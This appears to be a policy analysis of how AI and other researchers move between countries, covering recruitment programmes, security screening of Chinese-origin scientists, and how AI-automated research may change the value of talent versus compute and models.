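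Surveys suggest a much larger departure of scientists than anyone has measured. Observer's *Federal Science Funding Cuts Put A.I.'s Foundation at Risk, Experts Warn* (2025) cites a *Nature* survey in which about 75% of 1,650 American scientists said they were considering a move abroad. People who want to leave are more likely to answer such a survey, and considering a move requires no commitment. The same article reported that the United States had begun to lose more AI researchers than it gained, but Zeki's full-year figures do not confirm this.

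Other governments have tried to recruit these scientists. According to The Independent Singapore's *Trump's brain drain is America's loss*, the European Union promised €500 million, and a programme in Marseille called Safe Place for Science offers posts to researchers who feel under threat. Canada announced a larger scheme in December 2025, worth $1.7 billion over 12 years for more than a thousand researchers, according to News Anyway's *Why the World's Best Climate Scientists Are Quietly Moving to Canada* (2026). That is about $140,000 a year for each researcher. Finland promised one marine ecologist from California about $3 million over five years, which is more than four times as much per year.

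These programmes have persuaded some researchers to move, but most of the recruits named in the press study climate, biology or medicine. AI researchers need such programmes less, because American companies hire them whatever happens to federal grants. Canada lost 85 AI researchers in 2025, before its scheme could have had any effect, so the figures for 2026 and 2027 will be the first useful evidence. Recruitment money also does little good if ordinary immigration gets harder, as seems to have happened in France.

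Security checks discourage some of the people recruiters want. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to find economic spies, and many of its cases against researchers collapsed. Pal and colleagues cite research which found that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75% afterwards. The initiative ended in 2022, but the suspicion continued. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than a hundred graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document its researchers' ties to China.

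Governments have good reasons to check people who will handle sensitive technology, as the thefts from Samsung and TSMC show. But about 35% of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China, so a rule that excluded people by origin would remove a large part of the workforce. Checking each person for a specific job, as France does for its restricted laboratories, does less damage if the checks are quick.

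Middle powers could hire the Chinese researchers whom the United States turns away. Singapore and Britain would be natural places for them. An American partner might then refuse to share controlled technology with the laboratory that hired them, or insist that they stay out of the joint project. A country that wants both the researchers and the American partnership should keep the shared work in a separate building with its own staff list.

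### If AI does more of the research

Where researchers train and work may matter less if AI systems take over the research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had done. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that, among the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully, over half still needed human help. Both companies sell these models, so they have a commercial reason to present the progress favourably.

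If the trend continues, it will probably hurt countries with many engineers more than countries with a few excellent researchers. Models already write much of the code that junior engineers used to write, while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from 2024 (Pal et al.). AI may not be the only cause, but if companies stop hiring beginners, they will have fewer experienced people to promote in ten years. India has the most to lose because it exports both junior engineers and future experts.

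Automation would also make chips and access to the newest models more valuable relative to people. A good researcher in Toronto with an older model could fall behind an average researcher in San Francisco with the latest one. That would weaken the case for recruiting scientists without also securing the computing power and models they need.

A government can't rely on a developer's model to assess its own safety unless government staff can check the answer. A middle power that can afford only a few dozen top researchers would therefore get more lasting value from employing them in a testing institute than in a laboratory that tries to match American output.
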